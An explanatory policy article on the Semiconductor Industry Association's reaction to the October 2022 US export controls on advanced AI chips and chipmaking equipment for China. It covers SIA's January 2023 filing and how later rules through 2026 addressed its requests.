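# The Semiconductor Industry Association's response to the October 2022 US AI chip controls

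## What did the October 2022 rule do, and how did SIA first react?

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department released a rule that restricted China's access to the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips, parts for supercomputers, and the equipment it needed to make advanced chips domestically. It was the first general US control on AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the US chip industry's trade group, issued a two-sentence statement the same day. It gave a detailed reply in comments dated 13 January 2023 (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2023).

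The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued the rule. BIS acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Its rules make up the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial and "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Most of these controls require an exporter to apply for a licence, which BIS can grant or refuse, rather than banning the export outright. BIS can require a licence for any of three reasons, all of which it used in October 2022: the item is on the Commerce Control List, the buyer is on the Entity List (foreign organisations that US agencies regard as a security or foreign policy risk), or the buyer's intended use of the item is restricted (an end-use control).

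The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) represents nearly everyone these controls affect, which both helps it and makes its job harder. According to its *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2022), its membership covers 99% of the US chip industry by revenue and nearly two-thirds of non-US chip firms. Its membership page, *Join SIA*, lists separate classes for US companies that design or make chips, foreign chip companies with a significant US presence, and suppliers to the industry. The 2024 list in its *Board of Directors* includes chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm and companies that run their own factories, such as Intel, Micron and GlobalFoundries, but no makers of chipmaking equipment.

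These companies could want different things from an export rule. A designer of AI chips loses Chinese customers for its best products. A toolmaker loses orders from Chinese factories. A memory-chip maker may sell in China while competing with Chinese memory plants, so a rule that slows those plants down has some benefit for it. A foreign chipmaker with a factory in China mostly needs to keep that factory supplied.

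### Chips, computers and supercomputers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added two entries to the Commerce Control List. Entry 3A090 covers advanced chips, and 4A090 covers computers and components that contain them, so that nobody can avoid the control by shipping the chip inside a server.

A chip fell under 3A090 only if it crossed two lines at once. It had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips (not counting links to volatile memory). It also had to reach a score of 4,800 or more on this measure of computing power:

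trillions of operations per second (TOPS) × bit length of each operation

Multiplying by bit length puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits gives 4,800, as does 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip can run at several precisions, the exporter must use the one that gives the highest product. The speed used must be the highest the manufacturer advertises, excluding the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros in the data.

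Nvidia's A100, a data-centre processor, met both conditions. Its link to other chips ran at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the threshold. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia then made a version for China, the A800, with that link cut to 400. The A800 therefore fell outside 3A090 however fast it could calculate. Requiring both conditions kept the control narrow but gave designers an obvious way around it, which BIS closed in 2023.

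Nvidia probably needed a licence to ship the A100 even before the rule. Both Nvidia and AMD had said publicly that they needed licences for certain chips, including the A100 and its successor, the H100. At a public briefing, Kendler, the BIS official in charge of export administration, took a question about letters that BIS had reportedly sent the two companies some weeks earlier, but declined to comment on specific letters (Kendler, 2022, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*).

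BIS wrote an end-use control for supercomputers, which it defined as systems with at least 100 petaflops of computing power at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second.) An exporter who knows that a chip or computer will go into such a machine in China needs a licence, including for many products that fall far short of the 3A090 thresholds and would otherwise need none.

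### Factories, people and foreign-made goods

The part of the rule on chip factories worked differently from the part on chips, because the test was what the plant made. An exporter needed a licence for any item subject to the EAR, however ordinary, on knowing that it would help develop or produce chips at a plant in China that made any of the following:

- logic chips, which do the processing, with "non-planar" transistors (ones that rise above the surface of the silicon) or at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below;
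- DRAM, the working memory of a computer, at a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less, half-pitch being a measure of how tightly the circuits are packed;
- NAND, the memory used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

If a plant made both old and advanced chips, the rule covered both. A seller who did not know whether a Chinese plant met these thresholds still needed a licence to supply it with chipmaking equipment, materials, software or technology. BIS also added a new entry, 3B090, for a set of machines that deposit very thin layers of metal, and controlled items that would help Chinese firms build their own chipmaking equipment. Kendler said that only the United States produced the newly listed machines.

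Controls on American goods do not stop Americans from supplying or servicing foreign ones, so BIS added a US-person control. It covers US citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. They now needed a licence to ship, help to ship or service foreign items for the advanced Chinese plants. For example, an American engineer who maintained a foreign-made machine in a 14-nanometre plant in China needed a licence even if the EAR did not apply to the machine.

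BIS also controlled some foreign-made goods through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US control to items made abroad with specified US technology, software or equipment. It created one such rule for advanced chips and another for supercomputers, and widened a third for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including the National University of Defense Technology, the server maker Sugon and the AI company SenseTime. A foreign company making 3A090-class chips abroad with American equipment might therefore need a BIS licence to send them to China.

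BIS set a presumption of denial for licences, meaning it would refuse an application unless the applicant showed a strong reason to approve it. The main exception was for chip factories in China owned by companies headquartered in the United States or partner countries. BIS said it would judge those case by case, based on the level of technology, the customers and the compliance plans. It also let companies based outside China and other countries of concern keep using Chinese sites to assemble and test controlled chips until 7 April 2023, provided the chips went to customers elsewhere.

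BIS expected the rule to add about 1,700 licence applications a year, some 1,600 of them for the new chip and computer entries. That figure is a poor guide to the commercial cost, because companies that expect a refusal have little reason to apply, so most lost sales would not show up as applications. BIS also noted that it had not analysed the effect on small businesses and that the law did not require it to.

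### Why BIS acted, and why it did not wait for comments

BIS justified the rule by arguing in its text that China was using AI and supercomputers to speed up military planning, run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and track its own citizens. Kendler, citing National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan, described a broader aim, that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips and no longer settle for a relative advantage.

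The rule's most specific evidence concerns supercomputers. BIS cited its 2015 finding that the National University of Defense Technology had used US-made processors in the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 machines, which US agencies believed were supporting nuclear weapons work. Its argument on factories was less direct. BIS wrote that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove the barriers between civilian and military industry, made it hard to tell which chips would end up in weapons. Earlier controls on US persons generally applied only to those who knew they were helping a forbidden use, and BIS thought that under such a policy people could too easily be unaware of this. It therefore restricted the whole plant. That is a reasonable answer to the problem BIS described, but it also covers a great deal of plainly civilian production, and SIA's members were worried about civilian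 sales.

BIS issued the controls as an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public is invited to comment. It relied on an exemption in ECRA from the usual duty to give notice, and on a separate exemption for military and foreign affairs. For the new equipment controls, it also considered an ECRA procedure that includes a comment period, but rejected it because of the "urgent need" to counter China's actions. The Congressional Research Service has pointed out that Chinese firms may stockpile chips and equipment if they can see controls coming, which is a practical argument for moving quickly. But companies had to comply with a long and technical rule before they could point out its problems, and by Kendler's briefing on 13 October they had sent in more than 100 questions.

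The controls on chip factories and equipment took effect on 7 October 2022, those on US persons on 12 October, and those on advanced chips and supercomputers on 21 October. The rule appeared in the Federal Register on 13 October (87 Fed. Reg. 62186), and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened docket BIS-2022-0025 for comments, due by 12 December. Less than a week before that deadline, BIS moved it to 31 January 2023 to give commenters more time and let them benefit from its briefings on the rule. In January, BIS extended the controls to Macau, kept the same deadline, and said it would answer the comments in a later rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). The docket showed 49 comments by late February (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022).

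### SIA's statement, and two earlier ones

SIA did not oppose the rule on the day it was issued. It said it was assessing the impact and working with members and the government on compliance, and that it understood "the goal of ensuring national security". It asked the government to implement the rules "in a targeted way" and together with international partners, to level the playing field and limit unintended harm to US innovation.

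Both requests were close to what BIS was already promising. Its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), called the measures "targeted updates". Kendler told the briefing that multilateral controls work better than unilateral ones and that BIS would seek them for the new list entries. Any disagreement was about timing. BIS had consulted allies but acted alone, hoping they would follow. Until they did, foreign competitors could keep selling some products that SIA's American members could not.

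SIA had responded less mildly to some earlier export controls. In 2020 BIS issued two rules against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, using the foreign direct product rule to cover chips that foreign factories made for it with US technology. The *SIA Statement on Export Control Rule Changes* (15 May 2020) warned of uncertainty and disruption from the first rule, but called it "less damaging" to the US industry than the very broad approaches previously considered.

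Three months later BIS went further. It tightened Huawei's access to chips, added more Huawei affiliates to the Entity List and replaced a general licence that had softened the earlier restrictions, according to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *U.S. Expands Export Restrictions Against Huawei* (2020). This time the Semiconductor Industry Association said it was "surprised and concerned", in a statement of 17 August with the same title as its May statement. It predicted significant disruption from "broad restrictions on commercial chip sales" and argued that selling non-sensitive products to China funds research in the United States. A week later SEMI (2020), the association for the electronics manufacturing supply chain, said it was "very concerned" and argued that the new rule would ultimately undermine US national security.

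SIA's tone already varied before 2022, and it didn't depend only on the scope of the rule. The August 2020 rule targeted one company and its affiliates. The October 2022 rule applied to a whole country, including its chip factories, yet SIA's language was much softer. Lack of time to study the rule doesn't explain the difference, since SIA was also "still reviewing" the August 2020 rule when it condemned it.

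Surprise is a more likely explanation for the difference between SIA's reactions in 2020 and 2022. In August 2020 SIA complained of a "sudden shift" away from a narrower approach that the administration had supported. It had more warning in 2022, because BIS had told Congress in July that it was reviewing its China controls, and the letters to Nvidia and AMD were public. SIA also had other business with the Commerce Department, which was implementing the CHIPS and Science Act, the new law subsidising US chipmaking. Three days before the rule came out, SIA co-hosted a webinar on how companies could apply for the subsidies. SIA may not have wanted a public fight that week, though nothing in its statements shows that this was the reason.

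SIA took the rule seriously despite the soft wording. Within days, SIA called the rules "complex" in its newsletter, the *SIA Member Update*, and reported that many analyses by Chinese industry experts had disappeared from the internet. It took their disappearance as a sign that the impact on China was significant, and told members that Beijing might retaliate if it saw the controls as a fundamental escalation.

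## What did SIA ask for in its January 2023 filing, and why?

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) submitted a 17-page filing on 13 January 2023 that was far more critical than its October statement. SIA still accepted that "targeted" controls were necessary for national security, but it argued that the October 2022 rule was too complicated and that a control imposed by the United States alone would eventually hurt American companies without stopping China. It made nine general requests and asked many questions about what particular provisions meant.

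SIA's short summary of the filing, reposted in EMSNow's *SIA Comments*, lists five requests first. SIA asked BIS to weigh the harm done by complexity, publish proposed rules before final ones, involve allies, give foreign-owned chip factories in China a more secure licence, and list the Chinese factories the rule covered.

### The economic argument

SIA began with the reasons why American chip companies need to export:

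1. Overseas markets account for more than 80% of US chip sales.
2. China is the largest single market, with 36% of US chip revenue in 2021. It is also the largest market for chipmaking equipment.
3. Those sales pay for research. Only the US pharmaceutical and biotechnology industry spends a larger share of its sales on research and development.
4. The research keeps US companies ahead of their competitors.
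5. US leadership in chips is itself a national security issue.

If all of this is right, a control that costs American companies a lot of sales also weakens American security. SIA concluded that controls should be narrow, serve specific security objectives and be multilateral. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2020) had asked for the same thing in almost the same words when BIS was considering controls on "foundational" technologies, so it did not adopt this position in response to the October 2022 rule.

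The sales figures are the best documented part. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *The 2022 SIA Factbook* (2022) puts US companies' 2021 chip sales at $258 billion, 46% of the world total. China's 36% share of those sales would be about $93 billion. SEMI (2022) recorded equipment sales of $29.6 billion to China in 2021, out of $102.6 billion worldwide, with South Korea next at $25 billion. These figures include equipment from suppliers in every country.

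SIA gave no source for the 36% figure, and the study behind its argument has a much lower number. *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors* (Varas and Varadarajan, 2020), a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) study, estimated that Chinese device makers provided 22% of US chip revenue in 2018, or $49 billion. That estimate excludes chips shipped to China for products that foreign companies assemble there. SIA's figure probably includes them, although the two figures also cover different years. That revenue is less at risk, because a foreign company can move its assembly out of China and keep buying the same American chips.

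The 36% figure covers the whole Chinese market, but the rule closed only part of it. SIA wrote that the thresholds for advanced computing might for now affect only "a sliver of the commercial market". It did not estimate how much its members could lose.

The link between sales and research rests mainly on the BCG study. Varas and Varadarajan found that US chip companies spend 17% to 20% of revenue on research, against 7% to 14% in other regions. They described a "virtuous innovation cycle" in which research leads to better products, better products win market share and higher margins, and the extra money pays for more research. They then estimated what would happen if the cycle went into reverse:

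| | Restrictions on listed Chinese companies continue | US bans all chip sales to Chinese customers |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in US chip revenue | 16% | 37% |
| Fall in research, if it stays at the same share of revenue | 13% | 30% |
| Fall in research, if companies also protect shareholder returns | 25% | 60% |

The projected cuts in research depend on assumptions about how companies would behave. A company that loses Chinese sales could accept lower profits for a while instead of cutting research. The study offers one historical case, the North American telecoms equipment makers Lucent, Nortel and Motorola, whose combined revenue fell by 45% between 2000 and 2005. They kept research at 12% of revenue, so it fell from $12 billion to $6.7 billion, and they lost ground to European and Chinese competitors. This makes the assumptions plausible, but those companies faced a worldwide slump after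 the dot-com bubble, a bigger shock than losing sales of some products in one country. The October 2022 rule doesn't match either BCG scenario, since it applied to all of China but to a limited set of products and factories.

SIA commissioned the BCG study, although BCG took full responsibility for the analysis and conclusions. In the filing, SIA called it only "a BCG report". It also cited a second study, on the global supply chain, which it described as a joint report with BCG. Much of the supporting evidence therefore came from the industry itself, though that doesn't make the numbers wrong.

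Evidence also suggests that selling to China was not enough to protect the American lead. SIA's *The Growing Challenge of Semiconductor Design Leadership* (2022) reports that the US share of chip design revenue fell from over 50% in 2015 to 46% in 2020, and attributes the decline to growth in other regions, especially South Korea and China. Most of that period came before the tightest restrictions on Huawei, and all of it before the October 2022 rule.

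SIA's last premise was that chip leadership matters to security. To support it, SIA quoted the House and Senate versions of the 2021 defence bill and cited the Defense Department and a 2017 report by the president's science advisers. BIS would probably have agreed. But the size of the American lead also depends on China's progress. If a control slows Chinese chipmaking more than it slows American research, the lead grows even while American companies lose money. SIA's argument holds only if the controls slow American research more, at least in the long run, and SIA didn't compare the two effects in its filing.

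### Foreign rivals and design-out

SIA came closest to making that case in Comment II.B, on allied controls. It wrote that the rule would become "both ineffective and counterproductive" unless close allies soon imposed similar controls on their own exporters.

SIA argued that unilateral US controls would be ineffective because foreign companies could sell China most of the goods and services that American companies could not, either immediately or after some time. It said the controls would also be counterproductive because those foreign companies would spend the income on research and outcompete their American rivals.

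The foreign direct product rules were supposed to limit this problem by extending US control to some foreign-made goods. SIA objected that BIS had applied these rules only to advanced chips, supercomputers and listed companies, and had left out most of the controls on chip factories. It also objected that the rules work only as long as foreign companies use American technology, software or equipment. A foreign company can escape the rules by replacing its American machines, so the rules give it a reason to replace them. SIA expected this "design-out" to happen overnight for some products and over many years for others.

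SIA thought design-out would spread well beyond the goods the rule covered. By its count, the EAR now contained nine kinds of foreign direct product rule. To apply most of them, a company has to find out whether a foreign machine, perhaps bought years ago, was made with particular kinds of US technology. SIA expected many companies to avoid American products rather than do this work or risk a mistake. It suggested that this "psychological impact" might in many cases far exceed the direct effect of the rule. It also said that other companies would misunderstand the rule and ship goods without the licence they needed.

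The filing gives no figures or named companies to support this, but the BCG study gives some. Varas and Varadarajan reported that Huawei had replaced American parts making up about 15% of the chip content of its Mate 30 phone, released in September 2019. Huawei had little choice, since it was on the Entity List. But the BCG model projected larger losses from Chinese companies that were not listed. If the existing restrictions continued, US companies would lose $8 billion a year from replacements that the export ban forced, and $19 billion from customers who switched suppliers as a precaution.

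That result depends heavily on which products have substitutes. BCG assumed that customers would replace at least half of their American supply if a well-established foreign alternative existed, and none of it if US companies held more than 90% of the world market. US companies held more than 90% of the market for graphics processors, the type of chip used for AI. BCG's case that customers would quickly design out American chips is therefore weakest for the chips in entry 3A090, although BCG also warned that Chinese technology companies were starting to design their own.

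Other critics worried more about Chinese chip designers than about other foreign ones. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, summarised the criticism that followed the earlier restrictions on Nvidia and AMD. Critics argued that Chinese AI chip companies had struggled because they could not match American products, and had too few customers to catch up. The controls would now give them those customers. Controls by allied countries do little to address this problem. SIA mentioned that Chinese capabilities would "certainly advance over time", but its proposed remedy targeted competitors in allied countries.

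SIA said that its request was also a matter of law. It relied on three provisions of ECRA:

- Section 4812(b)(3) requires the president to "seek to secure the cooperation of other governments" when imposing end-use controls.
- Section 4811(3) requires the government to keep evaluating controls so as to avoid harming US leadership in science, technology and manufacturing.
- Section 4811(4) states that unilateral controls on items widely available abroad are generally less effective.

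These provisions support SIA's policy argument better than its legal one. The duty is to *seek* cooperation, and SIA itself commended the administration for "serious attempts" to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later replied to commenters in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) that ECRA allowed it to act before a multilateral agreement was in place.

SIA argued that many allies could act under existing laws. Since the early 1990s the US and its allies had passed "catch-all" controls, which let a government restrict otherwise uncontrolled exports and services that might help a country of concern build weapons of mass destruction. SIA cited the relevant Dutch and Japanese provisions. The obstacle was therefore political, because an ally would have to accept that helping an advanced chip factory in China could amount to helping a weapons programme.

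If the allies refused, SIA wanted BIS to license American goods and services for civilian use in China wherever a comparable foreign substitute was available and outside US control. For services by US persons, the substitute had to be readily available "in both quantity and quality". This would have put American companies back on equal terms with their competitors, but it would also have lifted much of the control wherever a foreign company had a good enough product. The proposal also relied on separating civilian from military use, which BIS had said it could no longer do reliably in China.

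SIA's basic case for allied controls had support outside the industry. CSIS's *Properly Protecting U.S. Security* argued that working with allies would be more effective than relying on the reach of US law, and feasible because the few other competitive manufacturers were in countries that shared American concerns. In *Kevin Wolf Testimony*, Wolf, a former BIS official, also argued that new controls had to include the other producer countries to be effective and not counterproductive. He did not object to BIS moving first, though. In *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, Rasser and Wolf (2022) wrote that the administration had got the rule's scope, scale and timing right, despite some flaws.

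### Notice, lists and licences

Most of the other requests were about how BIS made and ran the rule. SIA asked BIS to return to "regular order" by publishing significant rules as proposals, and to delay the effective dates of new rules so that companies could prepare. BIS had probably consulted its technical advisory committees, which include industry experts, but SIA understood that they had very little time. SIA thought the supply chain questions were too complex for the committees anyway.

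SIA also questioned BIS's decision not to use the ECRA procedure for "emerging and foundational technologies", which includes a comment period. It argued that Congress had created the procedure with exactly this kind of control in mind. China-specific controls on chips were generally the first example given at the hearings, and BIS had named AI chipsets in 2018 and chipmaking equipment in 2020 as technologies it was studying under the procedure. SIA has a fair point about what Congress expected, but it did not discuss the risk of stockpiling during a comment period.

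SIA asked for a list of covered factories because a company that sells ordinary chemicals or spare parts may be several purchases away from the final user and have no easy way to learn whether a Chinese plant makes 128-layer memory. Two exporters could investigate the same plant and reach different conclusions, and the more careful one would lose the sale. BIS had already published a non-exhaustive list of military end users to help with a similar rule. SIA wanted the new list to be exhaustive if possible, and accepted that it would need to change as plants did. An exhaustive list would have shifted the burden of mistakes from companies to BIS, because any advanced plant that BIS missed could have bought freely until the next update.

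SIA wanted a public licence, lasting at least two years, for four chip factories in China owned by multinational companies. According to press reports, BIS had sent them private letters allowing supplies to continue for one year. SIA welcomed this but said that chip factories and their suppliers plan years ahead. Suppliers also had trouble relying on a letter addressed to somebody else.

SIA also asked for better information about the controls. BIS had previously released figures on licences for Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, but they left out applications still under review (many of which BIS later refused), notices that it intended to refuse, applications it had returned without a decision, and the conditions attached to approvals. These omissions would make BIS look more generous than it was, and SIA wanted any future figures to include all of this information. SIA offered to collect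 anonymous data from its members on the rule's economic effects. It also asked BIS to tell at least its advisory committees the reason for each existing control on electronics and computers.

### How far back along a supply chain?

Comment III.B.b shows why SIA thought the rule was so hard to follow. Suppose an American company sells sensors to a German pump maker. The pump maker sells its pumps to a Japanese toolmaker, and a few of the toolmaker's machines go to a Chinese factory making 14-nanometre chips. SIA asked whether the licence requirement for items used at such a factory also covered the sensors.

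SIA also asked whether, if it did, every transfer of sensors would need a licence, even if only, say, 2% of the pumps ended up in machines for covered factories and nobody could tell which 2% when the sensors were sold. On the broadest reading, a single customer's certificate that *some* of its products would go to a covered factory could create licence requirements all the way back up the supply chain, for thousands of suppliers of common parts.

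A narrow reading, covering only direct sales to the factory, would also create a problem, because a Chinese plant could then obtain American parts through foreign companies that built them into something else. SIA asked BIS to specify how far the duty extended, but did not propose a limit itself. The request was reasonable because the rule carries penalties.

SIA's other questions included whether a workshop that makes photomasks, the patterned plates used to print circuits, counts as part of a chip factory if it is in a separate building. SIA also asked whether US persons needed a licence to send invoices, run human resources or give legal advice for a business that supplied a covered plant.

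### Would the thresholds move?

SIA also asked whether the technology thresholds would stay fixed or change over time. It warned that as chips get faster, laptops, phones and even cars might eventually exceed the thresholds. It cited consumer encryption and satellite positioning software, which governments had once controlled strictly but later released because they had become too common to control. This is consistent with the general principles in SIA's *Export Control*, which include not trying to restrict items that are too widespread for a control to work.

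SIA had reason to ask because US policy had changed. On 16 September, three weeks before the rule, Sullivan (2022) announced in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project* that the United States was ending its "sliding scale" approach, under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He said it now had to keep the largest possible lead in advanced logic and memory chips, the aim that Kendler later cited when presenting the rule.

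Under a sliding scale, an American company can expect to sell older products to China once better ones exist. If the aim is the largest possible lead, there's no obvious point at which a product becomes safe to sell. *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, called the speech a major change in US strategy. SIA noted that the new policy was not in the rule or the EAR, and asked BIS to confirm it so that companies could plan.

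Sullivan's speech also contained a partial answer to SIA's economic argument. Export controls were one part of a plan that included $52 billion for American chipmaking and research under the CHIPS Act, so the administration was not relying on Chinese customers alone to pay for the US lead. The money could soften a loss of revenue but not replace it indefinitely, because it had to cover factories as well as research, and US chip companies had spent $39 billion on research in 2018 alone, by BCG's count. Sullivan also promised that industry would have a chance to give input "at the right time", but SIA evidently wanted that chance before the rule came out.

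Despite these complaints, SIA did not ask BIS to withdraw the rule, nor did it propose different chip thresholds or factory limits. It also didn't dispute that China was using advanced chips for military purposes. Its only questions about the AI chips themselves were what would persuade BIS to approve a sale despite the presumption of denial, and whether proof of a purely civilian use, such as healthcare or gaming, would be enough.

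## Which requests were met, and did SIA's predictions hold?

SIA got part of what it asked for. Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own controls, BIS rewrote the confusing test for AI chips, and some foreign-owned factories in China received a more secure licence, which BIS later withdrew. But BIS kept issuing major rules before asking for comments. Some evidence supports SIA's prediction that American companies would lose business to foreign rivals. Its prediction that American companies would cut research had not come true by late 2024.

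It is unclear how much SIA influenced these changes. BIS received 43 relevant comments on the October 2022 rule, and several commenters made the same requests. BIS answered the comments by topic without naming the commenters.

### Allied controls

SIA's biggest request was for allies to join the controls. In 2023, under American pressure, Japan and the Netherlands tightened their own controls on advanced chipmaking equipment. Both controlled particular machines, but neither copied the American restrictions on supplying almost any item to an advanced Chinese plant or on what a country's own citizens could do there. In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (2024), Gregory Allen acknowledged that the allied rules did not fully match the American ones, but thought they were important for stopping Dutch and Japanese companies from supplying what American companies no longer could.

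In interviews about the rules, two companies told GAO, Congress's audit office, that poor international coordination hurt toolmakers more than chip designers, because American toolmakers have strong foreign competitors. GAO reported their comments in *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, published in December 2024.

BIS tried to close the gap in December 2024 with new foreign direct product rules, which could put a foreign-made chipmaking machine under US control if it contained a single chip made with American equipment. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, the rules could conceivably cover every such machine in the world.

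BIS then exempted machines shipped from countries with equivalent controls. It listed 33 countries, including Japan and most of the EU, as exempt from some of the equipment restrictions. A Dutch toolmaker could ship a machine from the Netherlands under Dutch rules, but American rules would apply if it shipped the same machine from a plant in Malaysia. South Korea was not on the list, although its toolmakers could supply substitutes for some American deposition machines.

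This addressed SIA's complaint that the foreign direct product rules left out most of the factory controls. It also gave foreign toolmakers a new reason to avoid American technology, as SIA had warned, though in 2024 they had almost no way to avoid it. Even chip factories in China used American equipment.

BIS adopted a weaker version of SIA's fallback proposal, which was to license civilian sales wherever China could buy a foreign substitute. Under the EAR provisions amended by BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS reviews licence applications case by case where a foreign product does the same job and needs no US licence. That removes the presumption of denial, but BIS can still refuse.

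### Factories in China

For a time, BIS gave Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean memory makers with factories in China, more than SIA had requested. In October 2023 it made their Chinese plants "validated end users", which let suppliers ship approved equipment to them without individual licences. The permission had no end date. BIS withdrew this status from the end of 2025 and gave the two companies annual approvals for 2026, so they were again planning one year at a time, as they had under the private letters of 2022.

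SIA had also wanted a complete list of the Chinese factories covered by the rule. BIS instead added more organisations to the Entity List, including 140 across China and three other Asian countries in December 2024. For some of the listed plants, the terms of the listing replaced the end-use control, so suppliers no longer had to work out what those plants made.

But a list only helps with plants that BIS knows about. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker YMTC had obtained American equipment through shell companies and partner firms.

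### The chip test

The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed with commenters that its October 2022 test was ambiguous, partly because the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation". In October 2023 it replaced the old score with "total processing performance" (TPP) and set out how to calculate it.

The new test was also harder to avoid. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence for China even if its link to other chips was slow, so the rule covered Nvidia's A800. BIS also controlled some chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they had a high "performance density", meaning TPP divided by the area of the chip. Otherwise a company could have sold China several small chips in place of one large one.

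BIS made some allowance for ordinary products. It exempted chips with a total processing performance below 4,800 that were not designed or marketed for data centres, and said the controls did not apply to routers and switches. For some other chips, an exporter could notify BIS and learn within 25 days whether it needed a licence. Companies had submitted 66 such notifications by the time of GAO's report.

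BIS made the rule clearer, but it also extended the chip controls to many more countries and to companies with a Chinese parent company, wherever they operated.

SIA had asked whether the thresholds would move as technology improved. BIS replied only that it would review them regularly. In January 2026 it left the thresholds alone but relaxed its licensing policy for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. This group includes Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Applications to export them from the United States to China moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on several conditions:

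- Sales to China must not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau must not exceed half the amount shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

President Trump had also announced a 25% fee for the US government on these sales, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra.

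With these conditions, BIS partly answered SIA's question about what would persuade it to approve a sale, although having a civilian buyer is not enough for approval. The official reason for the change also resembles SIA's argument. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". BIS linked the change to Trump's announcement and did not mention industry comments.

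In practice, the policy looks like a partial return to the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected in 2022, since China may now buy powerful chips that are no longer the best.

### Notice and comment

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refused SIA's request to publish significant rules as proposals first. BIS denied that it had abandoned its normal practice. It said most of its earlier rules had been final or interim final, and that the best-known exceptions dealt with items the government already controlled. It also argued that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts.

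BIS made smaller concessions. Most provisions of the October 2023 rules took effect after 30 days, and BIS planned to invite public comments for its annual report to Congress. It also promised an accurate account of any licensing figures it released, but said the law limited what it could disclose.

GAO reviewed 145 public comments on the 2022 and 2023 rules and interviewed four companies, an outside lawyer and two industry associations. It found ten kinds of complaint, many the same as SIA's. One was that two engineers could interpret the same provision in completely different ways. GAO also identified six ways BIS had responded, such as publishing answers to common questions, clarifying definitions and creating licence exceptions. Some of the people interviewed thought BIS had improved but still wanted it to go back to issuing proposed rules.

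BIS officials told GAO that they began work on the first rule in spring 2022, months before its release, which makes it harder to argue that there was no time for consultation. The stockpiling argument is stronger because it applies however long BIS spends preparing a rule.

BIS has not changed its approach since. It issued the January 2026 rule as a final rule with no comment period. In November 2026 it issued another interim final rule, this time to stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip controls by renting computing power abroad. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule.

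An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China or certain other countries. That is about 570 chips with 21,000 TPP each, the limit in the January rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that separate data centres count together if they are linked closely enough. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers. It took effect on 19 November, and the comment period runs until 19 January 2027.

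### Did foreign rivals take the lost sales?

The most detailed evidence comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper on American suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS had put on the Entity List or two similar lists. The paper compares these suppliers with other exporters to China that were of similar size and in the same industry, from three years before a listing to three years after it.

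The affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%. Their share prices fell by 2.5% more than expected in the 20 days after a listing, a loss of about $130 billion across 156 companies. Within three years, they had not replaced the lost customers with new ones at home or in friendly countries. Revenue rose at non-American companies that already supplied the listed Chinese firms, especially those in countries allied with the United States.

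This is the pattern SIA predicted, but the study does not measure the effects of the October 2022 rule. It covers controls on particular companies in many industries, and its share price and accounting data end in 2022. A rule for all of China leaves a supplier with fewer alternative customers than company-specific controls do, but the October 2022 rule also covered fewer products and uses.

CSIS found, however, that the Chinese revenue of the three largest American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate). Their Dutch and Japanese rivals also grew quickly in China. Chinese factories were probably stockpiling machines before the next round of restrictions, so this growth doesn't prove that the controls were harmless. In July 2024 the heads of two European toolmakers, ASML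 and ASM, told investors that Chinese purchases would probably fall as customers worked through what they had already bought.

American toolmakers also kept sales by shipping from other countries. In 2021 their equipment sales to China were worth 1.6 times as much as US equipment exports to China. By 2024 they were worth 3.1 times as much. The controls may therefore have hurt American factories and their workers even while the companies' sales grew.

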